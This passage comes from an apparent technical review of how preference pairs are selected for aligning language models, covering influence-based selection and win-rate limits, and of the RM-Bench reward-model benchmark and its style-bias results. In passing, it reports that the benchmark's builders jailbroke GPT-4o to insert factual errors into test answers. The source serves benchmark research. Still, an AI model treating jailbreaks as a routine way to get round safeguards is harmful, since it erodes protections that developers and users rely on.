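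PairRM both labeled the pairs and judged the results, but GPT-4 ranked the results in the same order. The remaining weakness is that PairRM applies one fixed standard to every pair, whereas human raters might disagree on many of them. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every label costs the same, although close pairs cost more to label.

### Whether a pair's value depends on the model

All these rules assume that a score can identify good pairs, though they disagree about whose score to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a pair can help one model and harm another. (This is not the team that proved the theorem about proxy rewards.) They measure a pair's value by its influence on held-out pairs:

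$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{held-out}},\; \nabla_\theta \ell(d)\big\rangle$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on training pair $d$. The value is positive when a training step on that pair would also lower the loss on the held-out pairs.

The researchers calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, split the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the low-influence pairs raised the loss on 300 test pairs. Training on the high-influence pairs lowered it at first and then raised it again, because the models widened the gaps on a few test pairs while doing worse on many others. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily.

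Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so the team replaced it with two scores that take about five minutes. One is the implicit gap, and the other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the held-out data. Their rule keeps the pairs in the middle range on both scores, which is 50 to 64% of the data.

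With Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval's prompts, the policy trained on the middle 64% of pairs beat the model it started from in 87% of comparisons. The figure was 78% for the full set, 76% for a random 64%, and 61% for the pairs the rule dropped. So even the dropped pairs improved the model, though by less. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with win rates of 72%, 64%, 64% and 58% in the same order.

This result partly supports both of the opposing rules, since it favors dropping the most negative gaps, as Gao's team did, and the widest, as Qi's team did. It conflicts with Deng's choice of the top tenth, but the scorers again differ. Zhang's scorer had just trained on the same pairs, so a very large gap could mean that it had memorized the pair, whereas Deng's scorer had seen only a small random sample.

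| Study | Score | Scorer | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Copies of the model, trained on the other half of the data | Easiest 50–60% |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap | An outside model | Smallest 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Unsigned implicit gap, before labeling | The policy | Smallest |
| Deng and colleagues | Implicit and external gaps together | Small models trained on a sample, and a reward model | Largest 10% |
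| Huang and colleagues | External gap minus implicit gap, both unsigned | A reward model and the policy | Highest 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit gap and loss difference | The model after brief training on the data | Middle 50–64% |

The evidence that a pair's value depends on the model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that their rule selected more of the same pairs for two models from one family than for models from different families. But selecting different pairs for two models doesn't prove that one model's good pairs would harm the other. Training each model on the pairs selected for the other would be a stronger test.

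Reweighting experiments come close to such a test. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving each Skywork pair more weight would change a reward model's errors, then retrained the model with new weights. The pair weights estimated with Gemma 2 9B also worked for Gemma 2 2B and 27B, but only partly for Llama 3.1 8B. Together with the similar results from Qi's three scorers, this suggests that much of a pair's value comes from the pair itself and carries over well within a model family, while a smaller part depends on the model.

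### What a chat win rate can detect

Most of these studies judge success by win rate on chat prompts, which is a poor measure of whether a model has learned fine distinctions. Suppose training on subtle pairs stops a policy from making a small factual error in 2% of its answers. Even if every correction changes the judge's verdict from a loss to a win, the win rate rises by only two points. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 19%, two independent measurements would have to differ by nearly four points to rule out chance with 95% confidence. Using the same prompts for both models reduces that threshold, but the judge will also miss some of the corrections.

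Many of the prompts give the policy no chance to make such an error. When selecting factual questions from AlpacaEval, RM-Bench excluded 286 of the 805 prompts because they were unrelated to world knowledge. On a prompt such as "How are you feeling today?", a policy can gain only through style.

A win rate can therefore show that a selection rule made answers more appealing overall, but not whether it taught the model to tell a right dose from a wrong one. A gain in style could easily hide a loss of accuracy. For example, Selective DPO achieved higher win rates while its performance on school mathematics fell.

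### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models in a way that separates small errors from style. One example has three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and the third makes the same mistake in a longer sentence. A reward model from 2024 scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longest answer scored highest despite containing it.

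The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts in four areas. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors into a copy, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong answer using known solutions or software tests. For safety, one response refuses and the other complies, and which is correct depends on whether the request is really harmful.

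Only the chat pairs are close to the minimal edits that some dataset builders recommend. The mathematics and code pairs contain separate attempts by one model, and the responses in each safety pair differ widely. These differences affect the overall score because it weights the four areas equally. The top-ranked model in 2024 scored 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code.

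GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Combining every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three levels:

- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

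According to the paper's abstract, leading reward models averaged only 46.6% under interference from style. In the results, 46.6% is the Hard accuracy of a single model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score of nearly 40 models, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on Easy and 74.7% on Normal. Several other models did better on Hard, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B-Reward at 56.1%.

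A score below 50% on Hard means that style often outweighs content in the model's ratings, since the same model got three quarters of the Normal pairs right. Normal accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether a reward model can detect a subtle difference, while the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shows how much style affects its ratings.

Wang and colleagues recently raised a Gemma 2 9B reward model's Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 42.4% to 56.6% by reweighting its training pairs. Easy accuracy fell by 14 points, Normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%, and the overall score barely changed. The model became less biased towards elaborate answers but no better at spotting errors. The weights came from losses on RM-Bench itself, so it was not an independent test, although accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by only 1.4 points.

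Scores on the overall test have risen since 2024. The *RightDiff* judge, for example, scored 76.1%. Wang and colleagues report that the series of models that best resists the influence of length and formatting on RM-Bench was trained on 26 million pairs, which its developers selected from a pool of 40 million. The benchmark was still in use in late 2026, when *RM-OPD* included it among eight test suites for reward models.

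A reward model that resists style can become biased against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong answer, then made the right answer about three times as long. An older model became more likely to choose the longer answer, but several leading models became less likely to, so they had replaced a bias towards length with one against it. Such a bias would raise the Hard score on RM-Bench because the right answer in Hard pairs is always the plainer one.

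RM-Bench scores tracked the quality of trained policies better than RewardBench scores did, but the evidence is too weak to establish that a better score leads to a better policy. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, with the policies trained against them by reinforcement learning. Across tasks in mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between a reward model's RM-Bench score and its policy's performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, it was 0.21 (p = 0.51). These p-values correspond to about a dozen data points, and the researchers used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code.

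RM-Bench would still be a better test of the competing selection rules than those their designers used. A developer could train four reward models, each on a tenth of a dataset's pairs: those with the most negative gaps, those with gaps nearest zero, those with the largest gaps, and a random sample. The developer could then compare the models' Normal accuracy on chat, mathematics and code. Both answers in each Normal comparison share a style, so a rule could come out ahead only if the model trained on its pairs were better at recognizing the error.
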